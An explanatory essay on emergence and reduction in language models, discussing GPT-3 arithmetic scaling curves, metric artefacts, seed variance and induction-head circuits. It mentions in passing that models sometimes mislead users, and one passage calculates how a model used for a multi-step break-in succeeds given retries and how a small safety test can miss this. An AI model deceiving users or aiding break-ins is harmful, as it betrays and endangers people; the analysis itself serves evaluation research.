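# Are AI behaviours emergent properties or summaries of lower-level mechanisms?

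## What emergence and reduction mean, and the levels at which a model is described

In philosophy and the sciences, a property is emergent if a whole has it but its parts do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends on dust, debris and ultimately particles, but which people can understand fairly well without knowing particle physics. Reduction means deriving what a whole does from what its parts do. Both terms now appear in debates about large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. These models do arithmetic, write software and sometimes mislead their users, though no programmer explicitly coded those abilities. Researchers disagree about whether "does arithmetic" or "deceives" names a property of the model in its own right or is only shorthand for a longer description of the numbers inside it.

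The disagreement matters in practice because the result of a safety test is a description of how a model does or does not behave. People who rely on the test need to know whether that description will still predict anything when the prompts or the model change.

### One sum, four descriptions

Take a model that receives the text "47 + 38 =" and continues it with "85". Before the model does anything, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, digits and short numbers. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. At the token level, the description of this sum is a list of probabilities: say 0.90 for "85", 0.05 for "75", and the remainder spread thinly over everything else. (The figures in this example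 are made up.)

The model computes those probabilities from the input through a long calculation. The calculation uses the model's weights, often many billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. It produces activations, which are intermediate numbers that change with the input. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads do part of this calculation. At each position in the text, a head selects other positions, usually earlier ones, and brings information from them. For example, one head might bring information about the 8 in "38" to the position where the answer has to appear. A circuit-level description identifies a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces much of its performance on one behaviour. For addition, it might list the heads that fetch the digits and the units that work out the carry.

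Researchers test such a description by intervention, which means changing an internal quantity and seeing what else changes. Ablation removes the quantity, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with its value from another run. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "47 + 31 =", saves the output of one head, and puts that output into the run on "47 + 38 =", where the correct answer is 85. If the model now answers "78", the head carried all the information about the second number that the model used. If it answers "88", which combines the first digit of 85 with the last digit of 78, the head carried only the information that determines the last digit.

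The behaviour level covers regularities across many inputs. For example, the model adds two-digit numbers, and when it makes a mistake it nearly always drops the carry, which explains the wrong answer "75". The task level covers only whether the model succeeds or fails at whole tasks, usually expressed as a score, such as 97 sums right out of 100.

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system, and all four levels here describe the same system. Token probabilities are the model's output, which a circuit helps to explain, so the token level is not the lowest. Behaviours and scores summarise what those probabilities lead to. The most detailed description considered here is the full set of weights and activations.

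### Four meanings of "emergent"

Machine-learning researchers often call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody would have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This is emergence with scale, which compares models of different sizes and implies nothing about the levels within any one model. Researchers may or may not be able to explain an ability in terms of a model's circuits, whether it appeared suddenly or improved smoothly with scale.

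The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, takes emergence to mean behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, often the system's components. Behaviour is novel, roughly, if it cannot be defined in terms of the comparison class, or if it shows features, perhaps striking ones, that the class lacks. It is robust if it stays the same under various choices of that class, or various assumptions about it. No single attention head adds two numbers, so addition is novel relative to the heads. Its robustness depends on whether, for example, the model still adds after losing a few heads, or after a second training run from different starting weights. Butterfield concedes that the definition is loose. What counts as striking is partly subjective, and he doesn't specify how many variations a behaviour must survive.

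In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposes what he calls an innocent form of emergence. As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises his account, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent when it can be derived from the starting state and the dynamics only by simulation. Simulating a language model means running it, and there is generally no other way to find out how it will answer an untried prompt. Most of what a model does is therefore initially a candidate for weak emergence. But someone who has worked out how the model adds, including how it drops carries, can predict its answer on paper without running it, which raises the question of whether its addition is still emergent. The philosopher Wilson objected that a definition based on derivability can only concern what people know, whereas Bedau meant to describe the system itself. A defender can answer that whether a shortcut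 exists is a fact about the system, even if nobody knows of one. That seems right, but proving that no shortcut exists is very hard, and in practice people tend to call a behaviour weakly emergent only because nobody has found one.

The British philosopher C. D. Broad set a much stricter standard for emergence in 1925. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that the characteristic properties of such a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts, alone or in other wholes. Broad still held that the parts and their arrangement completely determine these properties, through an extra law, "unique and ultimate", that governs wholes of that kind. He had chemistry in mind, and Butterfield mentions Broad's conjecture that some forces between atoms act only when enough atoms come close together. McLaughlin claims that quantum chemistry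 refuted the conjecture, but Scerri disputes this.

No laws of Broad's kind operate in a language model. A network with a trillion weights uses the same few arithmetical operations as one with a thousand, and anyone with the weights, the input and the program can compute the output. Philosophers now call views like Broad's strong emergence. They use "weak emergence" more widely than Bedau does, for any view on which higher-level things are real even though the underlying physics fixes everything about them.

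### Reduction and supervenience

"It's only matrix multiplication" is a loose claim of reduction. Butterfield uses a stricter notion, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in which reduction is deduction with the help of definitions. A theory of the whole reduces to a theory of the parts if we can add to the lower theory a definition for each term of the upper one, and then derive every statement of the upper theory. Butterfield allows these definitions to be any length, even a million pages.

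For language models, the deduction is the easy part, because a computer does it every time the model runs. The difficulty is in defining the higher-level terms. To reduce "the model scored 97 out of 100" on an addition test, we define a right answer as the numeral for the sum and count the right answers. Defining "the model dropped the carry" takes a line or two more. Nobody has a comparable definition of "the model misled the user" in terms of activations, and people would disagree about how to define it even in terms of text.

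Supervenience is a weaker relation, in which the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level also differs. Two copies of a model with the same weights, input and random draws in sampling produce the same text, provided the hardware's arithmetic is also the same (processors that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently). Almost nobody disputes this, because the program can be inspected and nothing else enters the calculation. But whether the text is true or does harm also depends on the world outside the model, much as the moral properties of an action depend, in Butterfield's discussion, on its relations to other things. For such properties to supervene on the lower level, that level must include the relevant surroundings.

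Supervenience cannot settle whether a model's "planning" is a property in its own right, a compound of lower-level properties or a word to drop. Butterfield recalls that the moral philosophers G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare both thought that moral properties supervene on natural ones, meaning that two actions alike in every natural respect cannot differ in goodness. Yet Moore took moral properties to be real and wholly distinct from natural ones, while Hare was an irrealist about them, and supervenience is compatible with both positions.

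In the 1970s and 1980s many philosophers proposed that a property is emergent if it supervenes on lower-level properties but has no finite definition in terms of them, only an endless list of conditions joined by "or". Butterfield rejects this proposal with arguments from logic. For language models it fails for a simpler reason, because the list is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the number of possible prompts is still finite because models accept prompts only up to some maximum length. Any property of a model's replies that supervenes on its weights and inputs therefore has a finite definition, namely the list of cases that show it. If definitions of any length count, all such properties reduce, so the useful question is whether a property has a short definition.

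Butterfield's main thesis is that a behaviour can still be emergent if somebody finds a short derivation of it. He says that of all the combinations of emergence and reduction, only behaviour that is both novel and deducible should surprise anybody. It seems surprising because a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. The conclusion can still be new partly because he defines novelty relative to a comparison class. A deduction about a network starts from the heads and their connections, but the network's behaviour is compared with that of each head on its own. Butterfield's own answer relies on limits, in which a quantity such as the number of parts grows without bound and the new behaviour can be deduced exactly.

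Many philosophers would not call Butterfield's examples reductions, because they require more of a reduction, for instance that it explain or that its definitions not group unrelated conditions together. He replies that the disagreement is partly verbal and that what matters is that someone has made the deduction. He also admits that emergence and reduction are easier to reconcile because his notion of emergence is informal and his notion of reduction formal. That is a fair worry about how deep the result goes, but the result still rules out two bad inferences. One is that a model doesn't really add because a researcher has traced its addition to twenty heads. The other is that the heads fail to explain the addition because the researcher cannot do without the word "adds".

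An older argument against reduction starts from multiple realisation, where several different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. Pain is the usual example, since whatever produces it in an octopus is presumably unlike what produces it in a human. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that a physical definition of such a property would be too mixed a collection to use in explanations or laws. Butterfield thinks Elliott Sober refuted them in 1999. Sober held that a derivation "peppered with the word 'or'" is still a derivation and can still explain why the higher-level law is true. Jaegwon Kim preferred to treat each variety separately and accept local reductions. Kim's approach suits engineers, because if two networks add by different circuits, someone repairing one of them needs to know the circuit that network uses.

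### Grouping states by hand

A higher-level description usually leaves out detail. Coarse-graining does this by grouping many detailed states into one, as when physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than its molecules. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) use coarse-graining to sort theories of consciousness in AI systems. They point out that supervenience and multiple realisation both follow from the grouping. Supervenience follows because each detailed state belongs to exactly one group, so two systems in the same detailed state must be in the same group. Multiple realisation follows because each group contains many detailed states, any of which realises it.

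The same paper contrasts a simulated hurricane, which makes nobody wet, with a simulated desktop calculator, which really adds. Addition survives the loss of physical detail because it depends only on the logical relations that the simulation keeps. But the paper also grants that coarse-graining doesn't favour one set of levels over another, and that there could be ten levels or a hundred. Some further test is needed to decide which groupings are worth using.

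A small example supplies one. A system has four states and takes one step at a time, with these probabilities of moving from the state on the left to the state at the top:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

States 1 to 3 move at random among themselves, and state 4 stays put. Put 1, 2 and 3 into a group A, and let 4 form a group B by itself. The chance of remaining in A is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, whichever of the three states the system is in. So A leads to A, B leads to B, and the two-state description predicts its own future with no help from the four-state one. Someone who knows that the system is in A, and wants to predict its next group, gains nothing by learning that it is in state 2. The group screens off the state:

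P(next group | present group and present state) = P(next group | present group).

Other groupings fail, such as putting states 1 and 2 in one group and states 3 and 4 in another. The system moves into the first group with probability 2/3 from state 3 but with probability 0 from state 4, so knowing only that it is in the second group is not enough to determine the probability that it moves to the first. For a grouping to work, all states in a group must have the same total probability of moving into each group.

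Suppose state 3 now sends the system to state 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise spreads it evenly over states 1, 2 and 3, while states 1 and 2 behave as before. If the system starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, it leaves group A with probability 0.1 at the first step, and at every later step for as long as it has stayed in A. An observer who sees only the groups can forecast a 10 per cent chance of leaving A each time and be right on average. But an observer who sees the state should forecast 30 per cent in state 3 and zero in states 1 and 2, so knowing the group no longer makes the state irrelevant to the forecast. Similarly, a model's average failure rate can be accurate even when an engineer could have used internal detail to identify which runs were more likely to fail.

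Screening off also depends on what is being predicted. If we want to predict the mark on one sum, the answer "85" screens off every activation that led to it. But it screens off very little if we want to predict what the model will do with 4,738 + 2,965, and the circuit may then matter a good deal. Butterfield comes close to the same idea when he discusses good variables, which are often autonomous, meaning that their equations contain no other variables. He sees this autonomy as the closest link between good variables and emergence, because autonomous variables keep their values when many other variables change, which is a kind of robustness.

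### Dennett's test for a real pattern

The groups in the four-state chain are exact, but few regularities in a language model are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test that tolerates exceptions. Dennett was asking whether beliefs are real, and he used pictures made of dots to approach the question. One picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots and ten white, forming five black squares, but noise has flipped some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" takes fewer, unless there is so much noise that listing the exceptions uses up the saving. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

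We can apply this test to the model that adds. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible totals, so a plain table of the model's answers takes about 76,000 bits. Suppose the model gets 300 of the sums wrong. Describing it as correct except in those cases takes about 21 bits per exception to identify the sum and the wrong answer, or about 6,300 bits plus the short rule. If every mistake is a dropped carry, the description only has to identify the sums, and the exceptions take about 4,000 bits. By this test, "adds, but sometimes drops the carry" is a real pattern in the model's replies.

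Dennett ties compression to prediction. His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Certain clusters of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, although no cell moves. In principle, one could build a computer of about 10¹³ cells out of gliders and other such clusters and have it play chess. Someone who sees the grid as a chess player can predict what comes next by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. These predictions are occasionally wrong, for instance when stray debris hits the machine.

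Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, separates what depends on the observer from what doesn't. How far a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, but the best trade-off between brevity, accuracy and effort depends on who is using the description and for what. He measures total length as the bits for the rule plus the bits for correcting its errors, and tries three rules on the string 0110111001101110 at one bit per error. Repeating "01" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating "01101111" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying the string out takes 16, so he picks the second rule. But the string is "01101110" written twice, so repeating that needs only 8 bits and makes no errors. A comparison of this kind finds only the best description among those tried.

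McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, denies that either compression or prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set equals any chosen pattern plus a remainder, and how well the pattern compresses the data depends on the remainder. A genuine cause may produce the pattern that compresses the data best. But rearranging the other causes at work changes the remainder, and with the right rearrangement a bogus pattern will compress the new data better, even though the genuine cause still produces its pattern. Prediction does not help either, in his view, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them with more noise, and any cut-off for noise is arbitrary. He concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world.

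Dennett's story about two gamblers offers a reply to the charge of arbitrariness. Jones bets on a simple pattern and budgets for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he bets on a more complicated pattern and budgets for fewer errors. Both get rich, so both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on cost and taste. But nobody gets to choose whether a pattern beats chance. Betting on one that predicts new data no better than chance will not make money, even if the pattern fitted the old data well.

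McAllister's point about changed surroundings still holds despite this reply. A description that compresses a model's answers to sums presented on their own may be useless for sums within a long story, even if the model uses the same circuit for both. Anyone who claims that a behaviour is real therefore has to specify the inputs for which the claim holds.

### Five questions for every case

Arguments about particular models tend to conflate these issues. Five yes-or-no questions separate them, and the answers can differ within a single case.

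1. Can the property be deduced from the lower level? The deduction has to use definitions that somebody has written down, since the list of all possible cases would make the answer yes for everything.

2. Does it predict more cheaply? The costs include computing time and human labour as well as bits, and the errors of the higher-level description count against it. Where the property screens off the detail, the saving costs no accuracy.

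3. Does it survive a change of measure? A regularity that appears under one way of scoring the answers and disappears under another, equally sensible one may belong to the scoring.

4. Can one intervene on it? In the four-state chain, "put the system in group A" is a clear instruction, because all three states in A have the same consequences for the group. Once state 3 leaks, the result depends on which state the experimenter happens to choose. An instruction such as "make the model more honest" can hide the same ambiguity.

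5. Do different mechanisms produce it? If they do, the higher-level description applies to more models than any one circuit does, and a repair that works on one model may do nothing for the next.

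## Multi-digit arithmetic scored by exact match

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave emergence with scale its usual definition. An ability is emergent if performance is near chance up to some threshold of model size and well above chance beyond it. The paper collected results that other teams had published, and arithmetic was one of its examples.

The arithmetic scores came from GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Each prompt gave the model a few worked sums and then a new one, a method called few-shot prompting. Exact match means that the model got credit only if the whole answer was right. The figures usually quoted for three-digit addition are about 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters (weights), 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*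 (2020), gives 80.2 per cent for the largest model and notes the "significant jump" from the second largest. Wei and colleagues wrote that three-digit sums emerged at 13 billion parameters, where most answers were still wrong, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion.

They also warned that such thresholds can move. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter Google model scored near chance, a newer Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, possibly because of better training data. The threshold for addition has since moved a long way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5 to 100 per cent on simple addition for four open models with no extra training in arithmetic or in following instructions. Three of them have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Simple addition no longer distinguishes good models from poor ones, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret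 the old curve.

### How small gains per token produce a steep curve

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the steepness came from the scoring. Their derivation starts from the loss on a single token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they assume that it follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with a constant c and a negative exponent α:

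loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting one token right is then

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)).

If an answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

exact match(N) = p(N)^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α).

For an answer of five tokens this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
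| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The exact-match score rises faster the higher p is. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the score when p is 0.5, and more than 3 points when p is 0.9.

We can test this on GPT-3. If the formula holds, minus the logarithm of the exact-match score equals L times the loss per token, so it should follow a power law, as the loss does. Scores of 1 and 8 per cent give 4.6 and 2.5. A power law through those two points predicts about 0.34 at 175 billion parameters, or a score of 72 per cent. The actual score was 80 per cent. The 1 per cent is rounded, and true values from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent would give predictions from 81 down to 63 per cent. The jump is therefore compatible with steady improvement,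 though a curve chosen after the fact and fitted to two points is weak evidence for it.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact match on long answers might disguise steady, compounding gains as emergence, but they argued that this could not be the full explanation. It does not explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps of a problem rises above chance, and sudden gains also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues reply to the second point that multiple-choice answers are usually graded 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so the right option's probability can rise gradually for a long time before the grade changes.

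### Where the independence assumption fails

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", and in an appendix that the assumption of a constant error rate per token is also false. They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

Carrying is one source of dependence. In 4,738 + 2,965 = 7,703, a model that misses the carry out of the units column writes 7,693, so one mistake makes two digits wrong. Models usually write the leading digit first, so they also have to work out each carry before writing the digit in the column it comes from.

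Errors may also cluster on certain sums. Suppose 90 per cent of answer tokens are right and each answer is five tokens long. If errors occur independently, exact match is 0.59. If the model gets every token wrong in a tenth of the sums and makes no other mistakes, exact match is 0.9, the same as the score per token. In that case, any jump in exact match must come from a jump in p. The formula therefore can't settle the dispute without measurements of how the errors are distributed.

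The per-digit accuracy p also does not stay constant as sums get longer. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists few-shot scores for the largest GPT-3 of 100, 80.4, 25.5 and 9.3 per cent on additions of two, three, four and five digits. If we treat each digit as a token and take the longest possible answers, the three-digit score implies a p of about 0.95. The same p would give 76 per cent on four-digit sums and 72 per cent on five-digit sums, far above the real scores. Longer sums must be harder per digit, or the errors must depend on one another in a way the formula omits.

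L is also not simply the number of digits, since numbers of seven, eight and nine digits are all three tokens long in the GPT models that *Tokenization counts* (2024) examines. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that large numbers are split into tokens unpredictably and that accuracy depends heavily on how often the inputs appear in text. GPT-3 was generally poor at adding large numbers but could solve 12345678 + 87654321.

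### Tests with other metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They scored the same outputs in two ways. On answers of four or five tokens, performance jumped at the largest model when scored by exact match. It improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer. This is good evidence that much of the jump came from the metric, but they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they would have missed a sudden change within that gap.

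A second test kept exact match and used more questions. A model that gets 3 per cent of sums right will score zero on a twenty-question test more than half the time, which makes it look unable to add. With enough questions, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks.

The team had no access to most other models that supposedly showed emergent abilities, so it turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. At most 5 of the 39 metrics used there showed signs of emergence. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in a hand-compiled list appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice grade. Combining these tests with about 40 metrics and 10 model families also gave tens of thousands of chances to find a jump by chance alone. The team then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A network that got steadily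 better at classifying handwritten characters seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when it had to get several images in a row right to score at all.

Average loss can fall smoothly as models grow, even while their answers change in a way that most people would call qualitative. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on correct answers falls smoothly with model size, both for arithmetic and for questions about who the first and second presidents of the United States were. On the questions about presidents, the smallest models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones put most of their weight on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

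Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some earlier claims of emergent abilities looked like mirages, but said they had not shown that language models cannot have such abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further and described the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments don't support that prediction, because they rescored tasks that people had already chosen, using existing models. Overall loss can also fall smoothly while single skills improve abruptly, since averaging many abrupt gains can give a smooth curve.

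### A threshold in training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most direct reply. Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss is the average loss per token on the text a model learns from, and a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

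Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. This holds only for models that share their data, tokens and general design, because losses on different text are not comparable.

On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Two of these, MMLU and C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. The other two contain school-level mathematical word problems in the same languages. MMLU questions have four options, and accuracy stayed near 25 per cent until the loss reached the threshold.

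To answer the metric objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, and the threshold remained at about the same loss. The measures were the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this is not a sign of ability. If the right answers are evenly distributed, a model that always answers A with certainty averages 1.5 and one that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. They suspect that the smooth Brier curves of Schaeffer and colleagues reflect the same effect, with only the largest model doing better than guessing. This suspicion depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised their scores.

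This is strong evidence that changing the metric does not remove every threshold, but it bears less directly on arithmetic. Du and colleagues did not test plain sums, and they scored the word problems only by exact match, so the original objection still applies to those problems. The change they found is also milder than a jump, since scores stay at the level of guessing until a definite point and then rise gradually. Still, anyone watching the scores before that point would have had no sign of the rise, which is the part of the claim that matters for forecasting.

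### Two groups of training runs

Most scaling curves have one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units digit, and the prompts marked the positions of the digits, which makes this generalisation easier.

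At many sizes the scores fell into a high group and a low group, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one particular size. Someone who trained only one network at each size would probably have seen low scores up to some point and high scores after it, which would have looked like a breakthrough.

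The average can therefore mislead in the opposite direction from exact match, by making a jump look smooth. Suppose an average score rises from 0.33 to 0.59. Every model may have improved, with p rising from 0.8 to 0.9 on five-token answers. Or 31 out of 100 runs may have scored 0.95 at the smaller size and 60 at the larger, while the rest scored 0.05. The averages are the same, but in the second case no model follows the smooth curve, and moving from the low group to the high one is a real jump.

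Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups by measuring each answer's largest loss on any single token, a continuous quantity that is large whenever one digit goes badly wrong. The two groups remained under this measure. No run generalised well with fewer than three layers or only one attention head per layer, and the scores split into two groups as soon as networks exceeded this minimum. But most runs failed until the networks were considerably larger, so the size at which a single run succeeds can greatly overstate the size a task requires.

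Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset their last layers in 80 different ways, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25 per cent or more. The larger model's runs all scored around chance or better. The split in the smaller model also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (p < 0.001).

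The split at this size seems to come mainly from whether a model has learned to answer with a letter. That can't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models already scored 25 per cent before it and improved from the start on another multiple-choice test. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the distribution of ordinary training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, with no trace of the two groups. Loss may therefore not screen off the random seed near a threshold in the way that it screens off size.

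Nobody has trained 200 copies of GPT-3, so we don't know whether its arithmetic would have split like this. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) provides some further evidence of real breaks in small networks. It reports simultaneous discontinuities in several continuous measures of the text, including word length and vocabulary.

### Three claims about the same curve

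People in this debate confuse three claims: that the jump in scores is an artefact of the metric, that the ability itself is an artefact, and that the ability can be deduced from token probabilities.

The case for calling the jump an artefact is good for GPT-3's arithmetic and weaker elsewhere. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence so that it depends on the model, task, metric and prompt together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence should hold up when the metric and prompt change, when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and when the mechanism is checked. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic does not survive a change of metric.

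It doesn't follow that the ability is an artefact. When the per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the model goes from getting about 3 in 100 five-token sums right to about 95. The model's answers have changed, and they stay the same however they are scored, including by edit distance. The derivation itself assumes that the model is getting better at arithmetic. If anything, the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the ability is more widespread, since they found some of it in small models that had seemed to have none.

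Showing that the ability itself is an artefact would require a different kind of evidence, such as evidence that the model had memorised the test. A high score can come from something narrower than knowing how to add. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds numbers of up to nine digits, and reports that the model had not learned general rules, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Whether it is wrong to say that the model "adds" depends on which sums we want the word to cover.

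The score can be deduced exactly from token probabilities, without assuming that tokens are independent. The probability that the model writes 7,703 is the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of the second given the question and the first, and so on to the end of the answer. If the program always picks the most likely token, we instead check whether the correct token is the most likely one at every step. Adding the results for all the questions gives the expected score. The score therefore reduces to token probabilities in Nagel's sense.

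The deduction uses the large model's own token probabilities, which are unavailable until the model is trained. So a score can be fully deducible from them and still be impossible to forecast from smaller models. The reverse is possible too, as the rough forecast for GPT-3 suggests. Being able to deduce the score also doesn't show whether it jumped, because a jump in the token probabilities would carry over into the score.

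An exact-match score is a poor guide to intervention. Better carrying, more practice on common sums or a lucky seed could each raise it to 0.9, but they would have different effects on longer sums. The score is also weak evidence about mechanism. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On new sentences that distinguished the rules, some networks followed the correct rule almost every time and others almost never did. Their answers to the training examples could not have revealed this difference.

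In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would rather ask whether a simple internal mechanism accounts for the ability, whether intervening on that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism makes further detail about the weights unnecessary for predicting the behaviour. Researchers have traced a few sudden gains to particular attention patterns. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested this way.

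### When only a wholly correct answer counts

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, which seems right. They also grant that the best metric depends on what people want, and people often want the whole answer to be correct. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care less about a benchmark score than about whether a system can do the mathematics needed to file their taxes. A single wrong digit makes a tax return wrong, and edit distance doesn't measure by how much. If each digit is a token, writing 1,703 instead of 7,703 counts as one error but puts the total out by 6,000, while writing 7,699 counts as three errors but puts it out by 4.

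Using a model to carry out a break-in is similar, because a chain of steps usually fails if one step does. If the model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of completing a 50-step chain. That chance rises to 61 per cent if it succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, and to 95 per cent at 99.9. The rise is steep because success is defined as completing every step, but a successful break-in would still do real damage.

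But an attacker may be able to try again. A model that succeeds 3 times in 100 is little use to someone who gets one attempt and can't check the result. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, and can tell which of them worked, has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a safety test with twenty questions, that model would score zero more often than not.

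## Copying from context and the circuits found for it

An arithmetic score contains little evidence of how a model got its answers. Researchers know much more about how models copy text from earlier in a prompt. If a story introduces a character named "Orla Quint" and "Orla" appears again many sentences later, a language model will usually predict "Quint" next. If nobody had written the name before, the model can't have learned it in training, so it has to get it from the prompt. In general, the model reads A B ... A and predicts B.

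In the best-known explanation, two attention heads in different layers copy from context in two steps. At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component reads this list and adds its output to it, so later components can use the output of earlier ones.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it, which is A, and adds information about A to the residual stream. That position now contains two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
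2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer finds the earlier position that came just after an A. A head does this by computing a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one, and it attends most where the two match. Here the query comes from the current token, A, and the keys come from the information that the previous-token head added. The best match is at B. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

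The order matters, because without the first step the key at B would contain no information about A. Neither head alone can copy from context, so copying is novel, in Butterfield's sense, relative to the heads. It is also easy to deduce, because the two steps together imply that the model will continue A B ... A with B, whatever A and B are.

### Heads that form as in-context learning improves

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked these heads to in-context learning, defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more context. This ability improved sharply during a short period of training, when induction heads also formed. In small attention-only models, interventions also showed that the heads contributed to the ability. In larger models the evidence was mostly correlational, so a common cause could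 explain both changes.

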